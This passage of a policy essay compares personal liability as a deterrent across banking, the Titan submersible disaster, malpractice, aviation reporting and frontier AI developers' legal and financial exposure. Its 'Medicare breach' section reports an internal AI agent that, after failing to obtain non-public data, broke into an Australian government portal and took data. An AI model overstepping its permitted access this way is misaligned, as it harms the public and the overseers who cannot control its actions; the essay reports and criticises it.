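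That does not prove that pay caused the collapses. The executives would have been far richer if their firms had survived, and they kept so many shares that Bebchuk and colleagues accept they did not see the end coming. Part of the money was ordinary pay for eight years' work. The figures cover only two firms, both chosen because they had failed. They do show that an executive can take a huge loss in the final year and still come out well ahead over his career, so the loss alone is not evidence that he had good incentives.

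### Why shares are a weak penalty

The historical studies and the study of the 2008 crisis seem to conflict, since bankers with more at stake were safer in the historical studies but did worse in the 2008 crisis. The most likely explanation is that they had different things at stake. A chief executive with more shares gains more if the bank does well, but once the bank's capital is gone, he loses nothing more if its losses grow. Koudijs and colleagues point out that shares in a highly indebted bank therefore mainly expose their owner to gains. Double liability increases what a banker can lose without increasing what he can gain.

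A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and can choose between two sets of loans. The cautious loans turn the 100 into 101. The risky ones turn it into 112 or 84 with equal chances, which averages 98. The table gives the average amount left for the owners after the bank repays its debts, ignoring interest.

| | Cautious loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital of 7, limited liability | 8 | 9.5 |
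| Owners' capital of 7, double liability | 8 | 6 |
| Owners' capital of 48, limited liability | 49 | 46 |

In the first row, the owners prefer the risky loans, even though these lose money on average. If the risky loans go badly, the bank is 9 short of what it owes, and its creditors or the taxpayer must cover that. Giving the manager more shares would strengthen his preference for the risky loans. Under double liability, the owners must pay 7 of the missing 9, and they switch to the cautious loans.

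The third row shows that losses on shares can be a real penalty if the bank borrows little. Capital of 7 is close to the average for the firms Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, and 48 is close to the average in New England in 1873. New England's bankers still had reason to fear double liability, because losses could be much larger than in this example. Three banks in Rhode Island wrote down about 80% of their loans after a single textile manufacturer went bankrupt.

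This explanation also fits a study of the crisis of 1893 by Charles Calomiris and Mark Carlson, which found that banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more shares. Koudijs and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that this was because banks at that time borrowed less and their shareholders had double liability.

This explanation is incomplete. Options give their holder even less to lose than shares do, yet Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks did worse when their chief executives held more options. Cash bonuses weren't associated with worse results either. If chief executives had deliberately gambled with creditors' money, we would expect some sign of it in these results. The arithmetic shows why shares may fail to make a banker careful, but not that the bankers of 2006 reasoned this way. Some may have been overconfident instead.

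Koudijs and colleagues conclude that a rich banker, or one with a rich spouse, should face a larger penalty than a poor one, because the same loss does less to his standard of living. They noted in 2018 that most proposals for taking back bonuses covered only explicit wrongdoing. Such rules would do little about reckless but legal loans.

### Deterrence or removal?

The clearest evidence here is about deterrence. The protected presidents in New England were already borrowing more before the panic of 1873, and so before it had removed anybody. Koudijs and colleagues also mention an experiment in which loan officers chose more carefully among hypothetical loans when they bore more of the losses.

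The results from the Great Depression are harder to classify. All the double-liability states in the comparison had adopted the rule by 1893, at least 36 years before the crash. The prospect of paying may have made their bankers careful, but earlier failures may also have ruined the careless ones and left more cautious bankers in charge. Aldunate and colleagues did not follow individual bankers, so they cannot separate the two effects.

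Martin Van Buren, governor of New York and later president, warned that double liability might instead attract shareholders of "low character". The worry was that people with little money would be the most willing to hold the shares, because creditors could take little from them. Aldunate and colleagues report that later research does not support this concern.

Direct evidence of removal is limited to a few cases. The three Rhode Island banks replaced their presidents after the textile manufacturer's bankruptcy, although nobody prosecuted them. Koudijs and colleagues do not report whether the replacements were more careful. They also cite David Schoenherr's study of a Korean reform that let managers keep their jobs after a bankruptcy. Firms took more risk after the reform. This suggests that the threat of removal can deter risk-taking, which is different from improving a group of managers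 by removing its worst members.

The Depression figures also show why a high failure rate is a poor measure of how well a system learns. More banks disappeared under limited liability than under double liability, because more of them got into trouble. Many were taken over, which does not necessarily end the careers of the people who made the bad loans.

Double liability ended partly because shareholders resented it. By the 1920s many of them had no part in running their banks, and during the Depression they received demands for money when they could least afford to pay. Deposit insurance also seemed to make the rule unnecessary. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that double liability had worked mainly through managers and directors, who typically owned many shares. If so, a modern version would have to apply to the people who run a bank, since most shareholders have little control over its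 lending.

Extra liability may have disappeared in Britain for a different reason. Turner (2024), *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, describes research with three colleagues. According to a summary from the London School of Economics, they found that as insurance companies grew, they could rely on their size and stability instead of their shareholders' liability, and became more likely to reduce it. The researchers speculate that the same was true of British banks, which gave up the last of their extra liability in the mid-1950s.

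## When does personal exposure fail to prevent harm?

Personal exposure can fail to prevent harm because decision-makers are honestly mistaken, as many bank chief executives seem to have been before the 2008 crisis, or because they cannot pay for the damage. Exposure can also lead them to hide their mistakes or avoid useful risks, and who bears the losses sometimes depends on luck.

### Sincere error

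Stockton Rush was the co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On June 18, 2023, he was piloting it with four others aboard when the hull imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five instantly. Few decision-makers have had more skin in the game, since Rush was risking his life and had also lent the company large sums of his own money to keep it going.

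The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes more than five years of warnings. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the carbon-fibre hull. The company fired him five days later. That spring, more than 20 submersible experts signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices.

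In December 2018 Rush took Titan down to 3,939 metres alone. Like eating the mushroom, this was a display that only someone who trusted the hull would have made. Four months later he made another deep dive with three others. One of them, who owned a submersible himself, heard noises like gunshots and wrote to Rush that they suggested a defect in the hull. Rush's trust in the hull was sincere but mistaken. An inspection in May 2019 revealed a large crack, and OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull.

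OceanGate's director of engineering, rather than Rush's own exposure to the risk, kept that hull away from the Titanic. He refused to approve the 2019 expedition, and Rush fired him too. The engineer told investigators that Rush had said somebody had to take the blame for the hull and that it would not be Rush.

OceanGate built a second hull. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan was surfacing from its 80th dive, and afterwards the sensors showed that the hull was responding differently to pressure. Rush had told people that these sensors would give ample warning of a failure, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) found that OceanGate's analysis of the data was flawed. Rush left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season. Four years earlier, the person in that post had blocked the expedition.

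The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Rush had misled passengers about Titan's safety margins and exaggerated the number of test dives. He may have lied about the evidence while believing that Titan was safe, and his presence on board suggests that he did believe it.

Stockton Rush's loans to OceanGate probably did nothing to make him more careful. If he had cancelled the 2023 season, the company might have collapsed without repaying him, so the loans gave him a reason to keep diving. Investigators found that the need to make Titan look fully operational to investors influenced several decisions that year.

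Research on large companies suggests that overexposure can be a sign of bad judgement. Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. When the share price has risen well above that level, a cautious person would usually cash in some options, because his job and much of his wealth already depend on the company. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) studied 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994 and classed chief executives as overconfident if they held such options until the options' final year. These executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company in a given year. Investors also reacted worse to their purchases, with the buyer's shares falling by an average of 0.90% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

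These executives typically lost money by holding on to their options, which suggests they weren't acting on good inside information. They also preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash, which is hard to explain if they simply enjoyed risk. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the measure against four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with candidates for senior jobs. Those who later held on to their options had scored lower on listening and openness to criticism, which fits the overconfidence explanation. But only 67 candidates became chief executives of public companies, and only nine of them held on to their options.

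Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that overconfident executives overinvest when their firms have plenty of cash and cut back when they would have to raise money from outsiders. These executives think outsiders undervalue the company, so outside money seems too expensive. Rush's personal loans removed some of that restraint by letting OceanGate carry on when other money was short.

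Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that heavily invested chief executives may take more risk, but they offer two replies. The first is that chief executives still have more to gain than to lose, which is true of options but does not apply to Rush in his submersible. The second is that an executive who understands risk poorly is more likely to be ruined, so exposure will eventually remove him.

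Exposure did remove Rush, but four other people died with him. By then OceanGate had lost several employees who had seen the danger, so selection inside the company had worked against caution. If the hull had failed on his solo dive, only Rush would have died. But a rule that the boss must go first would not have been enough to protect passengers, because a carbon-fibre hull can weaken with each dive. OceanGate never worked out how many dives its hull could survive, so one safe descent was poor evidence that the next would be safe.

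### Inability to pay

Exposure can also fail when the decision-maker fully understands the danger. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so he will treat the damage as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that such people will engage in too many dangerous activities and take too little care over them.

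The two invented strategies show how easily a penalty can fail when the agent can't pay it in full. An agent who owes 10% of strategy B's loss of 150 should pay 15, which is enough to make him prefer A. But if he has only 5 to lose, he comes out 4.9 ahead with B, because he expects to earn 9.9 before the loss arrives. A gives him only 0.25, since he can afford his share of its small losses. He will therefore choose B unless he stands to lose more than 9.65. Once his share of the principal's loss exceeds what he can lose, a larger loss makes no difference to him. The same is true of an AI company whose system could do more damage than the company is worth.

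When an injurer can't afford to pay for all the harm he might cause, a negligence rule can prevent accidents that strict liability would not. Suppose a $2,000 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 6%. It is worth buying because it prevents $4,000 of damage on average. But suppose the injurer has only $30,000. Under strict liability, he pays for any accident he causes, up to that amount. The precaution therefore saves him only 4% of $30,000, or $1,200, and he won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. Without the precaution he expects to lose $3,000, and with it he owes nothing, so he will spend the $2,000. This works only if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been.

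OceanGate had little to pay with. A customs declaration cited by the NTSB valued Titan and its launch system at about $4.2 million, and the implosion destroyed the submersible. The U.S. Coast Guard did not recommend civil penalties because the company had permanently ended its maritime operations. If Rush had survived, the investigators would have recommended that the Justice Department consider prosecuting him over the other four deaths.

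Taleb and Sandis argue for money damages on the grounds that a blind man has no sight to lose, but a financial penalty has the same weakness against a man with no money. Hammurabi's code could still punish a penniless builder with death. Shavell similarly notes that prison may deter people whose assets are too small for financial penalties to work, though it is expensive for society.

The usual remedy is to require insurance, because few judgment-proof people will buy enough voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium covers damage he would never have had to pay for. Compulsory insurance makes him take that damage into account when deciding whether to engage in the activity. It also makes him careful if the insurer can see his precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot see them, he may be less careful than before, because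 he no longer stands to lose even his own $30,000.

A government can instead require anyone entering a dangerous trade to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions but cost only about $100,000 on average. A $2 million requirement would exclude some owners who could easily pay the average cost and would have run the plant with reasonable care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that both remedies can keep out people with few assets who should be allowed to take part.

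Evidence from the oil industry suggests that insurance requirements can work. Judson Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental costs they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped. But insurers can price the damage from an abandoned well because it is familiar, and it would be much harder for them to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

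### Concealment and excessive caution

A person who fears punishment for mistakes may become more careful, but may also hide mistakes or refuse work where they are likely.

Fear of malpractice suits can lead doctors to protect themselves rather than their patients. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of being sued, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Pennsylvania's doctors were in a dispute over rising insurance premiums and had a reason to complain.

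Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) uses a better comparison. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue for negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Military hospitals also closed at various times, which moved patients from one system to the other for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. It implies that the threat of lawsuits causes some waste, though much less than the survey might suggest.

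Caution that protects a doctor does not always protect the patient, so 5% may not be reasonable even to someone who worries about rare disasters. A surgeon who turns away a difficult case avoids the risk of a lawsuit, but the patient still has the disease and may have to travel further for an operation. The penalty then recreates the agency problem, because the surgeon benefits from a decision that can harm the patient.

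Aviation regulators have dealt with concealment by limiting punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

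The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA may still record it but will usually waive the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

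A 2001 Danish law gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents promptly. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports from its controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment explains only part of the increase. Naviair learned of hundreds of problems it would otherwise have missed, though the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

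Taleb could answer that pilots still have skin in the game even if the regulator leaves their licences alone, because they could die in a crash. That is a good reply for pilots, but not for the Danish controllers, who work safely on the ground and reported far more once they had less to fear. Taleb and Sandis's rule could still apply to serious negligence and actual accidents, which these schemes leave open to punishment. Applying it to every error would do harm, because it would discourage people from reporting near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone dies.

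OceanGate's safety manual encouraged employees to speak up, but the U.S. Coast Guard found that the threat of dismissal discouraged them. The company's maintenance records mention only 12 incident reports, and OceanGate could not find any of them for the investigators. After OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, he complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which had a backlog and never began an investigation. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew his complaint ten months after making it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists this ineffective whistleblower process among the factors in the disaster.

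### Luck

Punishing people for bad outcomes also means treating equally reckless people differently. Two drivers speed through a town, and a pedestrian steps in front of one of them. That driver may go to prison, while the other gets home without learning that he did anything dangerous.

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in a 1976 paper. His main example was a version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, and that Gauguin could not know beforehand whether he would succeed. On Williams's account, the decision was a mistake if Gauguin turns out to be a bad painter, but if an injury on the way stops him from painting, nobody finds out whether the decision was a mistake.

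Taleb and Sandis attribute to Williams the case of the two reckless drivers and the view that the one who kills is guilty of something worse. But in his paper, Williams discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The comparison between reckless drivers is closer to Thomas Nagel's reply to Williams at the same symposium. Nagel pointed out that we think it unfair to blame someone for what he could not control, yet we blame a careless driver far more if a pedestrian happens to be in his path.

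Taleb and Sandis answer that the two drivers are equally bad. Anyone who drives recklessly accepts the risk of killing someone, so he is responsible for the death if it happens and for having risked it if it doesn't. They add that nobody can excuse a long series of risks by pointing out that each one is small. If an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in tragedy, someone who performs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

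This is a reasonable answer about blame, but it makes their own rule harder to defend. If the drivers are equally guilty, it seems unfair that only one is punished. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis considered the possible defence that the law in effect enters both drivers in a lottery. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone and would then spend ten years in prison, each faces an average penalty of just under four days. They have taken the same risk of punishment, even though only one goes to prison. Lewis did not settle whether such a lottery is just.

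The lottery works well enough as a deterrent, because both drivers have the same reason to slow down. It is much less effective at removing bad drivers. Suppose again that 10% of drivers are reckless, and that accidents remove 5% of the reckless drivers and 1% of the careful ones each year. In the first year, 64% of those removed will be careful drivers, because there are so many more of them, and 95% of the reckless ones will still be on the road.

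An investigation can correct some of this by applying Williams's distinction. Titan's hull failed because of how OceanGate designed and treated it, so the disaster was good evidence against Rush's judgement. If another ship had rammed Titan on the surface, the same five people might have died, but the accident would have revealed nothing about the hull. Investigators can also judge a decision that turned out well. Titan dived again four days after the loud bang of July 2022, and everyone came back. That dive was reckless too, and OceanGate's sensor data could have shown it.

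Taleb and Sandis's view of the two drivers therefore supports punishing dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, as police do when they fine speeders. But somebody then has to judge how dangerous the conduct was, and Taleb and Sandis trust neither inspectors nor risk models to do that. A rule based on outcomes avoids this problem, but it sometimes punishes the wrong people and usually acts too late.

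### Belief and soundness

These failures limit what an observer can infer from someone's exposure. Rush piloting the vessel himself was good evidence that he trusted the hull, but a passenger who concluded from this that the hull was sound was relying on Rush's judgement. If a decision-maker can pay for only part of the damage, his exposure may not even show that he believes his choice is sound. The agent with 5 to lose, for example, would choose strategy B knowing exactly how bad it was.

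Where people are punished for admitting mistakes, a clean record may only mean that they have kept quiet. Luck makes the record even harder to interpret, since some reckless people never suffer a loss and some careful ones do. So exposure to a large loss that the decision-maker cannot escape shows at most that he believes in his decision. Someone who is free to report bad news has to examine the facts behind the decision to learn whether it is sound.

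## What do AI developers stand to lose if their systems cause harm?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By late 2026 the largest could afford almost any ordinary accident, but the law often does not make them pay, and a large enough disaster would still cost more than they own. The people behind a developer also have different things at stake.

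| | What they can lose | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Damages, fines, customers and, at worst, everything it owns | Victims must prove their case, and the company cannot pay more than it has |
| Shareholders | The value of their shares | Limited liability, and the chance to sell beforehand |
| Executives | Unsold shares, position and reputation | Earlier share sales, and a company that usually pays their legal costs |
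| Staff | Jobs and unsold shares | Earlier share sales, and demand for their skills elsewhere |

### Negligence and product liability

Someone who sues an American company over an accident usually has to prove that the company's negligence caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that this rule would not cover many AI harms. When a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understood. Weil thinks a developer that ran those tests would probably escape liability if a criminal bypassed the model's safeguards to commit fraud, even if the developer's engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

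A company can be liable for harm even if it followed normal practice in its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard, even if its rivals leave it out too. Such a claim would be harder to prove than the tugboat case, where everybody knew what a radio did. The person suing has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm, and researchers often do not know of one.

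Product liability can be easier to prove because it depends more on whether the product was defective than on how careful its maker was. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to bring such a claim against Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had used the company's chatbot heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product but did not decide whether it was defective. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, including how much they paid.

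OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces many more claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group behind several of them.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. As evidence that its commitment to safety was performed, they cite its app's age rating and what they say is a broken pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If they win, OpenAI will be penalised directly for misleading people, and the states probably won't have to show which missing precaution caused a particular injury.

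OpenAI can defend itself more easily when a user caused the harm. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The insurance journalist Matthew Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole sum. Anthropic had just put its revenue at a little over $5 billion a year, so the settlement equalled more than three months' sales. A year later, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its quarterly revenue was $16.8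 billion, and $1.5 billion was about eight days' sales. A penalty of fixed size therefore deters a fast-growing company less each year. The authors also had an easier case than most victims of an AI system would, because it concerned Anthropic's own copying rather than harm done by its models.

The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. But a revised directive on defective products covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and victims who sue under the directive do not have to prove negligence.

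### Fines and revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's similar SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the maximum fines in California, New York and the European Union with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $183 million a day.

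| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

For a company just above New York's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation amounts to 0.2% of revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns more than 130 times the threshold, so the same fine would be about 0.0015% of its revenue.

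California's SB 53 fines a developer that fails to publish its safety framework, fails to follow it, makes false statements about the risks of its systems or fails to report certain incidents. These fines also do not depend on how much harm a system does. A developer could meet these requirements, cause a disaster and owe the state nothing under SB 53, although victims could still sue under ordinary law.

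The European fine is large enough for a board to notice. For Anthropic it would be about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 1.5% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has in hand. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. Losing the European market would probably cost far more than the fine.

### What insurers will not cover

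Many business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are replacing it with explicit exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that by July more insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries that businesses without cover will put off using AI.

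It is hard to tell which losses an insurer's AI exclusion applies to. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over this because companies now use AI for everyday work such as writing advertisements and screening job applicants. If an employee publishes a libellous advertisement that an AI system drafted, the insurer and the company may disagree about whether the loss arose from AI.

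These exclusions affect AI's users as well as its developers. A business that cannot get insurance has more reason to ask the developer to cover its losses, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. A developer without insurance must also pay for more of the harm it causes, so the exclusions give developers more skin in the game for ordinary accidents.

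That stops being true once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the losses could exceed insurers' expertise.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when assessing new rules, so a million deaths come to at least $13 trillion. Axios expected Anthropic to list at more than $1 trillion (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Handing over $1 trillion would cover less than 8% of the loss. In practice the company could cover much less, because most of its value rests on future sales and customers would leave after such a disaster.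 Its cash would cover about 1% of the loss. Like Shavell's judgment-proof injurer, the company would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster killed one million people or two.

### Shareholders, executives and staff

The law limits shareholders' liability and also gives them a protection that other people lack. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As The State of AI points out, a company making such statements is legally liable to people who are deciding whether to buy its shares. A frank warning protects the company, because someone who bought shares after reading it cannot easily complain that Anthropic hid the danger. The warning does not reduce the risk to everyone else, who cannot avoid it by declining to invest.

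Anthropic has warned that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company owned by its seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share carries no claim on profits, so it gives the founders control without adding to what they could lose.

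Anthropic has also set up a trust that can elect most of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, just as judges have none in their cases, so they don't profit from a risky launch or lose money in a disaster. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Many executives and employees own shares, some of which they have already sold. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025. Existing shareholders will also sell some of their holdings in Anthropic's listing. Suppose a founder has shares worth $10 billion and sells 5% of them when the company lists. If a disaster later makes the rest worthless, he loses $9.5 billion but keeps $500 million. Despite that loss, he fails Taleb and Sandis's test for fund managers, because he cannot end up worse off than he was before he started the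 company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, so at that time he would not have lost or made money on shares if its value had changed.

Some plaintiffs sue executives personally. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a suit that names Altman as well as the company. No court has tested the parents' claim that stopping the drug contributed to their daughter's death. Companies usually pay their executives' legal costs and buy insurance that covers claims against them. Sellers reports that this insurance is becoming more expensive for Anthropic.

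The founders of Character.AI left before the lawsuits began. Garcia's son died in February 2024. In August, Google hired the founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and buy out its investors. Garcia sued in October. She also named the founders and Google as defendants, so leaving did not free the founders from the claim, but they had already profited by then.

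Reputation may matter more to these companies than it did to the banks. Nolan notes that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its business risks. The company also recruits people who care about safety. According to The State of AI, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and resigned in September. He described the company's safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. If more people like him left, Anthropic could find them hard to replace. However, employees can only react to dangers they know about.

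### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI system broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19 it tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

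OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of the company's test and training runs. OpenAI told the government 29 days later, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

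The known harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach may have extended to three other government systems.

Australian taxpayers paid for much of the response to the breach. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to investigate, and the government set up a taskforce and a review. OpenAI lost some goodwill. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's handling of the incident and told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The breach also gave the government another argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have paid a fine or compensation,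 and nobody there appears to have lost a job or contract over it.

A law like California's might not have changed much. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a break-in to a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

OpenAI deserved criticism for disclosing the breach slowly, but it found the breach by checking its own records. The prospect of a harsh penalty might have discouraged it from looking. In their lawsuits, the state attorneys general already cite OpenAI's admissions about a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives its opponents evidence that a less thorough rival would not.

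### What eliminates an AI company?

When AI developers fail, it is usually because they run short of money or fall behind. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own models, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon did much the same with the start-up Adept three months later, and neither Inflection nor Adept had caused a known disaster.

If developers fail for being slow or unprofitable but not for being unsafe, competition selects for speed. Suppose ten cautious developers each have a 20% chance a year of running out of money because they release their models late, and ten careless ones each have a 2% chance a year of causing an accident that closes them. After five years, about three cautious developers and nine careless ones will be left.

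Anthropic's finances suggest that it faces real commercial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, about 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments presumably stretch over many years, but Anthropic would probably still owe most of them if it held back a model for safety reasons. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months that Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, when customers disliked some of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. He also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

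Anthropic also warns investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how large the effect is.

Competition can also reward some kinds of safety. Axios credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals in June 2026 largely to its early focus on business customers. These customers have good reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, but less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. Anthropic has also shown that a leading developer can slow down without failing at once. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company delayed training its next model in November. It is too early to know whether it lost customers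 because of the delay.

The clearest counterexample is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, though it blamed the cost and the competition. Cruise also paid a criminal fine for filing a false report, but the $500,000 was trivial for a business that had cost General Motors billions.

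Cruise needed a permit to operate, and its accident had an obvious victim and took place on a public street. In most of the United States, a company doesn't need a permit to release a general-purpose AI model. The model's harms may be scattered among millions of users or, like the Medicare breach, go unnoticed for weeks. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so even if one failed for being unsafe, the survivors might be no more careful.

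### Would a shared catastrophe make developers careful?

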